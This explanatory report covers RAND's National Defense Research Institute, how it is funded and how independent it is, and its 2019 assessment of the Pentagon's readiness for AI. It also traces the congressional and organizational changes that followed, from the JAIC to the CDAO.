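# RAND's National Defense Research Institute and its studies of Pentagon AI

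## What the National Defense Research Institute is and who pays for it

The National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) is a research center that RAND, a nonprofit institution in Santa Monica, California, runs for the US Department of Defense. Its researchers study policy questions such as how to buy weapons, how to keep recruits, what strategy to follow and, more recently, how the armed forces should use artificial intelligence. They do this work for the Secretary of Defense's office and many other military bodies. In its best-known work on AI, a 2019 assessment that Congress required, NDRI examined how ready the Pentagon was to use the technology.

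In 2025, Executive Order 14347 allowed the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, Gallo (2026) treats the new name as a secondary designation. So the "Office of the Secretary of War" in recent documents is the same body as the Office of the Secretary of Defense in older ones.

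### What an FFRDC is

NDRI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body that works for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement and special rules. FFRDCs date back to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and engineers it could not easily hire on federal terms. Gallo counts 41 of these centers as of February 2026, of which the Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense 10. Most of the 41 are laboratories, such as Los Alamos, but 10, including NDRI, are "study and analysis centers", which supply advice rather than technology.

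The rules for FFRDCs are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying things. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, a memo from the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, told contracting officers to use a rewritten text from 1 February 2026. The provisions that were in section 35.017 are now in sections 35.401 to 35.409. The terms in the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, are much the same as before. An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term need that neither the government nor its existing contractors can meet as well. It gets special access to government employees, facilities, and data that may be sensitive or belong to other companies. In exchange, it must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully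 to its sponsor. The sponsoring agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after a review.

An ordinary contractor usually bids against rivals for each job and sees only the data that job requires. An FFRDC can receive work for years without such bidding, but its agreement must bar it from competing with other organizations for federal contracts, since it could otherwise use what it learned inside the government to beat them. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor if the sponsor allows it and private firms cannot supply the same thing. The ban on competing does not cover the center's parent, so RAND can still compete for government work through its other divisions.

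The main difference between an FFRDC and a government laboratory is that a contractor runs the FFRDC and employs its staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply.

People commonly call RAND a think tank, but a typical think tank chooses its own subjects, raises money for them and publishes when it is ready. NDRI has less freedom, and in return it can see material that a typical think tank would never get. Its work must fit the mission in its sponsoring agreement, and Gallo notes that at Defense Department centers the primary sponsor has to approve all work before it goes on contract.

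### NDRI's place inside RAND

RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which it describes as devoted exclusively to studies and analysis. Project AIR FORCE (dating from 1946) works for the Air Force, the Arroyo Center (founded in 1982) for the Army, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the Department of Homeland Security. The fourth, NDRI, covers most of the rest of the defense establishment. RAND's *National Defense Research Institute (NDRI)*, an archived page from about 2008, describes NDRI as the main source of analytic expertise for the Secretary of Defense's office "over the past 20 years", which puts its origin in the 1980s.

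RAND's National Security Research Division (NSRD) operates NDRI. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, NDRI's sponsors include the Office of the Secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function), the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defense agencies and the Department's intelligence organizations.

The division also works outside NDRI for the State Department, intelligence agencies beyond the Pentagon, allied governments and philanthropic foundations. RAND publishes a single list of the division's recent sponsors, in which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer appears alongside the Department of Commerce, Japan and South Korea. A study with the division's name on it may therefore have been done outside NDRI. The study's preface or "about" page identifies whether it was.

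NDRI has tended to organize itself along the same lines as the Pentagon. In about 2008 it had four centers, for international security, acquisition and technology, personnel, and intelligence, and RAND pointed out that these corresponded closely to the responsibilities of four under secretaries of defense. NDRI now lists four programs: acquisition and technology; international security; Navy and Marine forces; and personnel, readiness and health. This arrangement helps an under secretary's staff know whom to call. It also means that how the Pentagon divides up its problems shapes the research from the start.

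### From a sponsor's question to a report

A study normally begins with an office that has a question and a budget. The Department signs one umbrella contract for NDRI every few years, and offices buy studies through task orders under it, so they do not need to negotiate a new contract with RAND for each study.

The Department made its first purchases under the December 2020 contract in February 2021, when it added $12.6 million to a task order for studies, according to the announcement reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ003421D0006*, a contract database entry. The ten buyers included the under secretaries for policy, for personnel, and for research and engineering, as well as US European Command, Naval Air Systems Command, the Office of Net Assessment (the Pentagon's in-house group for long-range strategy) and the Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency. About $3 million came from an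 Army account and $190,000 from an Air Force account, even though both services have their own RAND centers.

Once the sponsor approves the work, RAND forms a team from its institution-wide staff of more than 1,000 researchers. The team gathers evidence and drafts a report, which RAND puts through peer review. As RAND described the arrangement around 2008, an advisory board of representatives from the main sponsors oversaw the research program.

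Whether to publish a study is a separate decision, and classified work is not made public. Under the federal rule for research contracts in general, the agency should share results with the rest of government and the private sector, subject to its own rules on national security and data protection. On a page that is now archived, RAND promised documentation for all its unclassified national security research. Readers outside government therefore see only part of NDRI's output and have no good way to tell how the rest differs.

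### The contracts

NDRI gets its money through a series of large contracts from Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative arm. GovConWire's *Contract Awards*, a trade news listing, records a five-year contract worth up to $384.8 million that ran to September 2020.

Its successor was the contract of 23 December 2020, which the Department announced the following February. USAspending, the government's public spending database, lists its ceiling, or upper limit, as $417,029,578. The Department held no competition, citing an exemption for essential research and development, and received one offer. The same entry files the work under "special studies", in a category labelled "not R&D". The pricing is cost plus fixed fee, so the government reimburses RAND's costs and adds a set amount. The contract was due to end in December 2025, but the database now gives an end date of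 30 June 2026. *Defense Award*, an entry from Federal Compass, another contract tracker, lists $353.6 million as actually committed, or roughly $64 million a year.

The current contract followed within days. On 2 July 2026, the Department announced an award to NDRI of $452,461,776, according to the notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The total would rise to $985,625,480 if the government exercises every option. The contract covers research, modeling, simulations and wargames. The Department committed no funds at signing.

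The $452.5 million award appears to be an umbrella contract, although GovConWire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* describes it as a single task order under a larger contract worth $985.6 million. The notice uses the term "task order contract", which means the umbrella itself, and the Department's numbering is consistent with that. The 2020 umbrella contract has a D in its number (HQ0034-21-D-0006), and the task order under it has an F (HQ0034-21-F-0060). The 2026 award, HQ003426DE016, has a D. Most likely, $452.5 million is the contract's value without its options and $985.6 million is its value with them.

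The contract's listed completion date, 1 August 2026, is almost certainly wrong, although it appears in both the Department's own notice and GovConWire's report. It would give RAND thirty days to do more work than it did in the previous five and a half years. The last two contracts ran for five years each, and $452 million is about what one would expect for another of that length. The year may be a typing error for 2031, though that is a guess.

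### Whether a client's own research center can be independent

The Department pays for NDRI's research, approves each project before it starts and has a large say in what the public gets to read. The general worry is that, even if analysts falsify nothing, awkward questions could never become projects or critical reports could go unpublished.

The rules require the sponsor to assess an FFRDC's objectivity, independence, efficiency, and speed before renewing its agreement. The sponsor therefore judges the center's independence, even though it has the most reason to dislike a candid finding.

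RAND's answer rests partly on its status as a nonprofit, with no shareholders and no weapons to sell. It describes NDRI's work as needing objectivity and "an explicit national-interest charter", and it also points to peer review. Nonprofit status removes the motive to recommend one's own products, which is a real problem with advice from defense manufacturers. A related rule for FFRDCs bars the Department from funding a center if one of its trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the Department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy. Review by colleagues catches weak methods and overdrawn conclusions. But neither nonprofit status nor peer review has much effect on which questions get studied, since those are chosen before there is anything to review.

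The federal rule contains another defense, probably a better one. It encourages long relationships partly because they are supposed to help a center stay objective. A center with a five-year agreement can risk displeasing a client more easily than a consulting firm that has to win its next job every few months. How far this holds for NDRI depends on how secure its income is, and the contracts offer less security than the agreement. Neither the 2020 contract nor the 2026 one committed any money at signing. The money comes through individual orders, which the offices placing them can stop.

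The risk of depending on one client became clear in 2025 at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also runs FFRDCs for the Pentagon. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing, and that the institute's president, Norton Schwartz, then received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for that office. Nothing in the report suggests that the institute was being punished for its findings, but its staff still faced layoffs. NDRI has some protection because it has many buyers. Ten offices were behind a single early order, so no one office could have closed NDRI by withdrawing.

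Gallo lists five concerns in Congress about FFRDCs: weak oversight by agencies, competition with private firms, "mission creep" into new kinds of work, contracts awarded without competition, and aging facilities. Slanted advice is not among them, although weak oversight and the lack of competition are both relevant to it. Outside critics have tended to side with industry. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to a report proposing a review of military laboratories and FFRDCs, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that the aim was to ensure their funding did not duplicate or compete with what commercial companies already do.

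In 2026, the Pentagon reviewed almost 90 laboratories and research centers. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* reports that the reviewers found the system "fundamentally sound" and saw no case for merging or closing institutions. These findings offer modest support for the FFRDC model and hardly any for the independence of NDRI's studies. The reviewers visited 30% of the FFRDCs and concentrated on buildings, staffing and the flow of money. They also worked for Assistant Secretary Joseph Jewell, who supervises these centers.

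Among RAND's other funders, a foundation that pays for a project on AI policy may have views about AI, and an allied government may want a particular answer about its own defense. Readers can fairly treat the projects they paid for with some suspicion. Those funders' interests are not a reason to doubt a study that the Pentagon bought through NDRI, where the relevant interest is the Pentagon's.

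## The 2019 assessment: what interviews showed about the Pentagon's readiness for AI

In August 2018, Congress used Section 238(e) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy, to order the Department of Defense to study AI. The senior official coordinating the Department's AI work had one year to report on recent advances, on the Department's "competitiveness" in the technology, and on how the Department should organize itself, recruit and invest. According to Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked NDRI to do the study in December 2018. Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Department had created that year to spread AI through the armed forces. By October 2019 he was also the coordinating official.

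Danielle Tarraf, who led the study, is a control theorist who works on the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable and working as intended. According to a biography hosted by GovExec, she taught electrical and computer engineering at Johns Hopkins University before joining RAND, where her work for defense and homeland security sponsors covered autonomy, communication networks and strategic decisions under uncertainty. In October 2019, shortly before the assessment came out, she published a RAND commentary on her main technical concern, titled *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable*.

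On 11 January 2019, Tarraf met the congressional staffers who had drafted the section. They wanted to know whether the Department was in a good position to build and buy AI, a narrower question than the comparison with China or Russia that the section's word "competitiveness" suggests. They had plenty of reports cataloguing AI technologies and did not want another, though they would welcome some "myth busting". They also wanted a method that would work for other technologies later, and they insisted that the assessment be independent.

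The team therefore asked how well the Department could build or buy, test, field and maintain AI at scale, which meant using it to its full potential across the Department and not just in pilots and demonstrations. The team called this ability the Department's "posture".

### How the team gathered its evidence

The team split posture into six dimensions. Organization covers strategy, leadership and money. Advancement covers research, prototypes and testing, while adoption covers buying, fielding and maintaining the finished technology. Innovation is how well the Department handles new ideas from inside and outside. The last two are talent and data, which includes the computers and networks needed to use it. Only the data dimension is specific to AI, so the framework is reusable, as the staffers wanted.

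Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews. The team held 68 with government officials (59 in the Department of Defense and nine at other agencies and advisory bodies), 25 in industry and nine at universities. Besides technology firms and weapons manufacturers, the team chose hospitals, which, like the Pentagon, run a mix of computer systems from different contractors, and investment banks, which use AI for a similarly wide range of tasks.

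The interviews lasted about an hour. To encourage candor, the interviewers took notes instead of recording and promised not to name or quote anyone. The team then sorted several hundred pages of notes under the six dimensions, and one researcher applied the detailed labels for each dimension. This kept the labels consistent, but no second person labeled the same passages as a check.

The team supplemented the interviews with six historical cases: earlier military AI, military software, the cyber workforce, drones, the 1970s "offset strategy" of answering Soviet numbers with better technology, and Big Safari, an Air Force office that quickly modifies aircraft for reconnaissance. Several of the cases are cautionary. In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency began a five-year, $3 million program on speech recognition. When the researchers demonstrated three systems in 1976, they and the agency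 could not agree whether the systems had met the goals, because nobody had fully specified the test in advance. The team used this history to argue that the Pentagon's AI plans needed measurable targets.

The team also used raw budget data to review the Department's AI investments. This review, the only mainly quantitative part of the study, is in a nonpublic annex.

### Three kinds of military AI, and a forecast

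The team declined to define AI. It asked 21 interviewees whether the Department needed a single definition: 11 said yes, six said no and four had mixed feelings. Instead, it sorted uses of AI by four factors:

- how much control the user has over the environment
- how much data, computing power and communication capacity is available
- how fast the system has to respond
- how serious a failure would be, and whether the user could recover from it.

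An algorithm that finds cats in web pictures for a user in the Pentagon has a large set of labeled pictures to learn from, ample computing power and no deadline. One that finds missile launchers in satellite images during a battle may lack the labeled images, the computing power and the time, even though the two tasks look alike to a user.

In practice the four factors tend to vary together, so the team could group uses into three categories, with blurred edges.

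| Category | Typical conditions | Example | Expected use at scale, counting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample resources, slow pace, recoverable failures | Managing service members' health records | Within five years |
| Mission-support AI | Between enterprise and operational | Project Maven, which helps analysts sort drone video | Five to ten years |
| Operational AI | Hostile, changing setting, scarce resources, fast pace, grave failures | The Aegis Combat System, a warship's defenses | More than ten years |

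The forecast of more than ten years was about newer techniques, chiefly deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn patterns from large sets of examples. AI of the kind used in Aegis has been on the battlefield for decades, as Tarraf pointed out in an interview, *The Digital Battlefield*.

In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the study, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) called the forecast a "rule of thumb" that assumed sustained investment from 2019. They expected exceptions, and the 2019 report mentions electronic warfare and cases where a failure would do less harm than having no system.

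The order of the three categories has better support than the dates. In 15 interviews, people with technical backgrounds put enterprise AI closest to use and operational AI furthest away, and nobody expected operational AI to reach scale first. The team took the five-year windows from the way companies plan and fitted the categories to them. The public report contains no calculation showing that mission-support AI needs more than five years. It also gives no figure for adequate investment, which makes the forecast hard to refute because anyone can blame a missed date on too little money.

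### Why testing was the main technical obstacle

Tarraf and colleagues used the Pentagon's term "verification, validation, testing, and evaluation" (VVT&E) for showing that a system is built correctly, does what is needed and performs safely. They judged that the methods available for AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, especially where a failure could kill people. Interviewees raised this problem in 16 of the federal interviews.

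Deep-learning models are brittle. Researchers had found many "adversarial examples", inputs with small changes that cause a model to make mistakes. An enemy has a strong incentive to look for them. All eight federal interviewees whom the team asked about such attacks considered them a serious problem with no clear technical solution.

Engineers already checked safety-critical control systems with mathematical proof and simulation, but neither method carried over well to AI. Proof gives strong assurance but becomes unmanageable for large systems. Simulation can handle larger systems, but it is hard to know how far to trust the results. Either method can leave out something that matters in the real world.

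Machine learning makes testing a bigger job because a model's behavior depends on its training data as well as its code. Testers therefore have to check the data too, and in 2019 it was not yet clear what that should involve. Some models also need retraining every few days or even hours to keep up with changing conditions, and two interviewees pointed out that each retraining requires a new round of tests.

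As a practical alternative, several people in industry suggested watching the system while it runs and stepping in when something goes wrong. This works only if the operators can spot a fault early, live with the consequences and take the system offline. All three conditions might hold for a bank that uses a program to sort email, but perhaps none would for the crew of a ship under missile attack.

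Commercial success is also a poor guide to military usefulness, because companies often optimize for different goals. The team cited testimony by Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, that commercial search favors precision (the share of a system's flags that are correct) over recall (the share of real targets that the system finds).

The team illustrated the difference between precision and recall with missile launchers in satellite images but gave no numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the images show 100 launchers. A cautious system flags 60 objects, 57 of them correctly. Its precision is 57/60, or 95%, but its recall is only 57/100, or 57%, because it misses 43 launchers. A looser system flags 300 objects, 95 of them correctly. It misses only five launchers, which raises recall to 95%, but its precision falls to 95/300, or about 32%.

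The cautious system is better for shoppers searching a website, who want good results at the top and will never know what they missed. For analysts hunting launchers, Tarraf and colleagues preferred high recall, which in this example produces 205 false alarms instead of three. That is tolerable as long as a person checks each flag, but the mistakes could be disastrous if a weapon acted on the flags directly. The right balance therefore depends on who or what uses the output, and a system that tests well in one role may be unsafe in another.

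The team described deep learning as "artisanal" because engineers had to build a model for each application and it rarely worked on others. That part of the technical argument is now dated, since general-purpose models handle many tasks without being rebuilt for each one, though this does not make them easier to test.

### What the team found inside the Department

The assessment found the Department's posture "significantly challenged" in all six dimensions. Its most detailed criticism concerned the JAIC, which sponsored the study.

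When the study began, the JAIC had a newly arrived director, a deputy and a small staff, mostly officers on loan from the services for six months. By the time of the interviews it had secured 75 positions for fiscal year 2020. Under the memo that created it, the rest of the Department had to coordinate with it on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year. But the JAIC could not direct anyone's spending or stop a program that clashed with the Department's strategy. It could list AI projects, but even that was difficult because the Department had no agreed way to decide which ones counted as AI.

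Few people outside the JAIC could tell what it was for. Some interviewees saw it as a library of good practice, and others as a future agency reporting to the Secretary of Defense. The team thought the confusion came not only from poor publicity but also from the Department's own indecision about the JAIC's role. The JAIC also had no five-year plan, and the Department's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics, so nobody could measure progress.

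The services took different approaches to AI. The Army's published AI strategy focused on combat uses, while the Air Force's dealt mainly with data and infrastructure. A brigadier general led the Army's AI task force. A captain, several ranks lower, co-led the Air Force's team, and Tarraf and colleagues took this as a sign that the Air Force was not seriously trying to centralize.

Data was a problem even for simple uses. Some interviewees described waiting most of a year for access to the data they needed, then spending up to six months working out what it meant. The team gave the example of an Army database that listed the number of tanks at a base. The number might include every tank there, only the working ones or only those assigned to a particular unit, and often no documentation explained which. Systems built separately could not exchange data, and contracts left it unclear who owned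 data that a vendor had processed. Poor or missing data had been a main barrier for both Project Maven and an early JAIC project on predicting repairs.

The Department could not count its AI specialists or plan their careers because they were scattered across job categories such as engineer, program analyst and operations researcher. Officials disagreed about whether to hire people who could build AI or people who could buy it well. The Department paid less than industry and hired slowly, but many interviewees thought the mission and the technical problems would attract good people. Staff who worked on personnel policy were the least likely to see an urgent need for change.

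### Eleven recommendations

The team made four strategic recommendations, which required major effort or institutional change. The Department should match the authority and resources of its AI offices to the goal of using AI at scale. It should work with industry and universities to advance the science and practice of testing. It should treat data as a critical resource by collecting it, preparing it and sharing it more widely. It should also make it easier for AI specialists to move between military, civilian and outside jobs, and be open enough to let them talk about their work.

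The seven tactical recommendations were more specific:

1. The JAIC should write a five-year plan with baselines and metrics.
2. The central AI organization in each service should do the same.
3. The JAIC should lead an annual or biannual review of AI investments across the Department.
4. It should also run a regular technical workshop where programs can share what they have learned.
5. Every funded AI project should include a budget for testing.
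6. All defense agencies should create or strengthen links between AI researchers, developers and the people who will operate the systems.
7. The chief data officer should consider releasing some data sets to outside AI researchers.

Tarraf and colleagues advised the JAIC to aim its first five-year plan at enterprise AI. They admitted that enterprise AI was less exciting than combat systems, but it had a better chance of success and would build the data and habits that combat systems would need later.

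The team offered two options for governing AI. The bolder one would give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and workforce, which would probably require help from Congress. The other worked within existing rules. A council under the JAIC's director would bring together one AI leader from each service, and each service would set up or strengthen its own central AI organization. Under both options, the director would present to the Deputy Secretary's main management forum at least once a year.

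The argument for a strong central AI organization came mainly from industry interviewees, who described companies that had begun with a central AI team and long-term funding from senior leadership. One thought that decentralizing too early would have hurt. The RAND team acknowledged that the Pentagon may be more like a conglomerate than a single company, since the services have long run their own affairs. Congress had also just decentralized acquisition through a reform, effective February 2018, that broke up the Department's central acquisition office and returned much of its power to the services. If neither option proved practical, the team thought the JAIC could still set standards and spread good practice, but progress would be slower.

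### Limits of the method

The interviews reflect the 2019 views of the people the team could reach. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that access and availability influenced whom they interviewed, especially in industry, where they wanted more interviews than they could get. Transportation Command is the only combatant command on the list of organizations, so the team got little direct input from the headquarters that would use AI in battle. The team also left out the national laboratories and other federally funded research centers. It said it left out the intelligence agencies too, although its list includes the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for them.

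The report attributes most opinions to "some" interviewees, without a count. Readers cannot tell whether that means three people or 30, and they cannot check because the interviewees were promised anonymity. The interviews are better evidence about obstacles than about remedies because, as the team noted, defense officials often agreed on the problems but often disagreed about how to fix them, sometimes within the same office.

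The study left out some important questions. The sponsor excluded ethics because another advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board, was already drafting principles. The sponsor and the congressional staffers ruled out a comparison with rival countries, so the findings cannot show whether the United States was ahead of or behind China. The team also assumed from the start that the Department should use AI at scale, and did not ask whether a few well-chosen systems would serve better.

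The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because the JAIC commissioned it and it recommended giving the JAIC more power. FedScoop nonetheless called RAND an "independent auditor". The finding that the JAIC lacked the power to coordinate is still fairly secure, because its founding memo gave it that duty and several defense interviewees confirmed that it could not enforce coordination. The team also bluntly criticized the JAIC for lacking a plan and a clear purpose. The recommendation is more open to doubt, because the team did not systematically compare organizations that centralized their AI work with others that did not.

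The staffers' insistence on independence helped in one respect by making the team answer to Congress as well as to Shanahan. RAND also had three of its own researchers and Frank Kendall review the draft. Kendall knew the subject well and worked for neither RAND nor the JAIC. But he had run the central acquisition office that the 2018 reform broke up, so he may have been more sympathetic to central control than a reviewer from one of the services.

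## What the Pentagon and Congress did after the 2019 assessment

When RAND published the assessment on 17 December 2019, the Pentagon accepted the criticism. Dana Deasy, the Department's chief information officer and Shanahan's boss, called the assessment a "thorough and thoughtful critique". According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Deasy said the Department would use it along with recent reports from two other advisory groups, the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI. Congress had created the commission, a temporary body, in the same act that ordered the RAND study.

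The JAIC's spokesman, Arlo Abrahamson, was more defensive. He said, with some justification, that the Department had "not been standing still" and that it and Congress had already reached some of RAND's conclusions. In October 2019, after the interviews had ended, Deputy Secretary David Norquist made the JAIC's director the senior official for coordinating AI. But Breaking Defense noted that the new role brought no control over the services' AI spending. The JAIC's own budget was growing quickly. FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* put its initial funding at $93 million and the Department's request for fiscal year 2020 at $268 million.

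### Whether the press got it right

Most press accounts stayed close to the report. Inside Defense led with the strategy's missing goals and metrics and the JAIC's lack of authority. Tadjdeh made the same points in *Defense Department's AI Posture 'Challenged'*, but listed significant problems in five of the six dimensions, omitting innovation. Kelsey Atherton went further in C4ISRNet, writing that the Pentagon "does not have a coherent strategy" for using AI and attributing that conclusion to RAND.

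Tarraf and colleagues credited the Department with an ambitious vision and a "far-reaching AI strategy", but complained that nobody could measure progress toward the vision and that the JAIC lacked the power to carry it out. They described the vision as "at odds with" the JAIC's authority and resources, and one could fairly call that mismatch incoherent. But RAND mainly wanted the Pentagon to set targets and give someone the power to meet them, while Atherton's opening suggests that the Pentagon needed a better strategy document.

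The distinction matters because the Department produced several strategies. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed nine of the Department's AI-related strategies and plans. It found that they did not fully describe the resources and investments needed or the risks of adopting AI. In November 2023 the Department released another strategy, covering both data and AI (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*). In August 2025 its leaders ordered another, due in 60 days.

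In January 2021 Tarraf and colleagues published their short summary of the study. AI Trends' *RAND Corp. Finds DoD "Significantly Challenged" in AI Posture* (2021) mistakenly presented the summary as an "updated evaluation". It repeated findings from interviews held in 2019, including the statement that the JAIC had not received the authority it needed, although Congress had just given the JAIC more authority.

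### What Congress gave the JAIC

The new powers came in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act's AI provisions, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), required the JAIC's director to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The director had previously reported to the chief information officer, according to a summary of the act by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. The change removed the JAIC from Deasy's office, which had welcomed the report. Congress guaranteed the new reporting line for two years, after which the Deputy Secretary could choose to keep it.

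Congress also told the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations within 180 days that would let the JAIC find, use and share the services' data and AI models. A separate provision, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*, gave the JAIC authority to buy technology, which the center had previously lacked, according to C4ISRNet (2020). The JAIC could spend up to $75 million a year on new contracts under this authority, a little over a quarter of the budget the Department had requested for it in 2020. The Department had to assign at least ten of its existing staff to handle the purchases. As enacted, the authority would expire on 1 October 2025.

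These changes fell well short of RAND's bolder option, which was to give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and workforce. Congress let the JAIC spend some money of its own but gave it no control over the services' money. To buy something jointly with a service, the JAIC's acquisition executive had to negotiate an agreement. Its access to data was the closest the JAIC came to having power over the services.

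The act did not adopt RAND's milder option either, at least not recognizably. RAND had proposed a council of AI leaders from the services, chaired by the JAIC's director, but Congress created a board made up entirely of advisors from outside the Department. Congress also required the Secretary to give at least one official in each military department a role in AI, a weaker version of the central AI organizations that RAND wanted in the services.

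RAND's advice and later policy matched most closely on where to start. RAND had advised the JAIC to begin with enterprise AI, and Congress told the Department to identify at least five uses for existing AI in management functions such as purchasing, personnel and auditing, and to pilot them.

### Whose advice Congress took

The act came a year after RAND's assessment and dealt with the same weaknesses, but its biggest change, a new reporting line, does not appear to have come from RAND. RAND had not specifically asked for one, only for a yearly hearing at the Deputy Secretary's management forum.

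The House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities proposed the direct line in an April 2020 draft, *H R 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*. That version had no two-year limit and put both senior defense officials and outsiders on the JAIC's board. When the subcommittee approved the draft, its chairman, James Langevin, said the changes were "in line with the recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI", according to Breaking Defense's *HASC Emerging Threats Bolsters JAIC* (2020). The commission had released its interim report in November 2019, six weeks before RAND released its study.

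The commission therefore deserves the credit for the reporting line. The strongest evidence of RAND's influence is Deasy's promise to use its report, but that promise covered three sets of advice. The report may well have had some influence in private, since Shanahan commissioned it and congressional staffers helped define its questions. But Abrahamson's account, in which the Department and Congress reached similar conclusions on their own, fits the public evidence at least as well.

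### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

In late 2021 the Department created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) by merging several organizations, including the JAIC, according to MeriTalk. The JAIC ceased to exist as a separate body in 2022. Tarraf and colleagues had expected a central AI office to become unnecessary once AI had spread through the services, which they thought would take ten years or more. The merger instead replaced the JAIC with a larger central office whose head still reported to the Deputy Secretary.

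On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the stated purpose was to carry out a White House plan for faster adoption of AI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg also gave Michael three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's founding charter. The 2021 act probably did not prevent the move, since its two-year guarantee had expired in January 2023 unless a Deputy Secretary had extended it.

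Formally, this undid the main change Congress had made. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the Department's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, told the same outlet that the office could now move "much more quickly" because the Department's innovation offices were under one leader. His argument has some merit, since RAND had wanted the JAIC to work closely with the research under secretary, and an office can report directly to the Deputy Secretary without getting much of his attention. But Mapes was defending his own office, and it is hard to tell who was right without the baselines RAND had asked for.

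On 13 November 2026 the Department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the Pentagon said the mission had not changed and existing programs would continue. The office also redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to publish the kind of information the CDAO used to supply. Without it, outsiders will find it harder to judge the Department's progress than they did in 2019.

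### The same complaint in 2025

A later RAND study, *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), suggests that the coordination problem persisted. It examines how the Department was buying AI that produces text and images for influence activities, which are efforts to affect what foreign audiences think and do. It is unclear whether NDRI or another part of RAND did the work, so this report treats the study as a comparison rather than as part of NDRI's record.

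The researchers interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 people from the Defense Department's influence organizations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. They found that separate units were improvising, that the department had no overall plan for using generative AI in influence activities, and that it invested too little, though many of the people they consulted would have benefited from more investment.

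RAND's study, published on 22 July 2025, proposed a milder remedy than the bolder option of 2019. A policy office in the Pentagon would coordinate the work and write guidance, the services would choose who did the buying, and the CDAO would provide shared infrastructure. About three weeks later, Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level.

### Testing, data and talent

Testing has the weakest record of the three. In early 2021, Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the JAIC, said that best practices were still missing and that the center was planning testing contracts, according to AI Trends. Congress required the Department to demonstrate something the JAIC had bought with its new authority and to explain how it had been tested. But neither the act's AI provisions nor Section 808 adopted RAND's recommendation that every AI project have a testing budget.

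RAND had also wanted the JAIC to work on testing with the Office of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth cut that office's staff in 2025, CBS News reported in its story on the Institute for Defense Analyses. The office oversees tests of all kinds of weapons, so the cut was not specifically about AI. But it left fewer people to work on testing, which RAND had considered the main technical obstacle, while the Department wanted to adopt AI faster.

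Progress on data has been more visible. By 2025 senior officials were making wide use of Advana, a system that combines data from across the Department. In September 2026 the Department announced that auditors had given a clean opinion on the financial controls of another system, the War Data Platform, meaning that they found the controls well designed and working over the period they examined. A database with good controls could still contain data that are hard to interpret, such as RAND's 2019 example of a count of tanks that nobody can explain. The Department does not expect a clean audit of its finances as a whole until 2028.

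The House subcommittee took up RAND's proposal to release some data to outside researchers, asking the Department to report on whether it could publish some for universities and companies to use.

Congress required regular reports on the service members assigned to the JAIC, including what jobs they moved to afterward and whether the assignment had hurt their careers. RAND had complained that the Department could not track its AI specialists, and the reports addressed this only for those who had worked at the JAIC. The Defense Innovation Board's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, from October 2019, had already given advice similar to RAND's, arguing that adopting AI would require many changes to personnel and organization.

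### The forecast, seven years on

By late 2026, RAND's five-year deadline for enterprise AI had passed, mission-support AI was inside its five-to-ten-year window, and most operational AI was not yet due.

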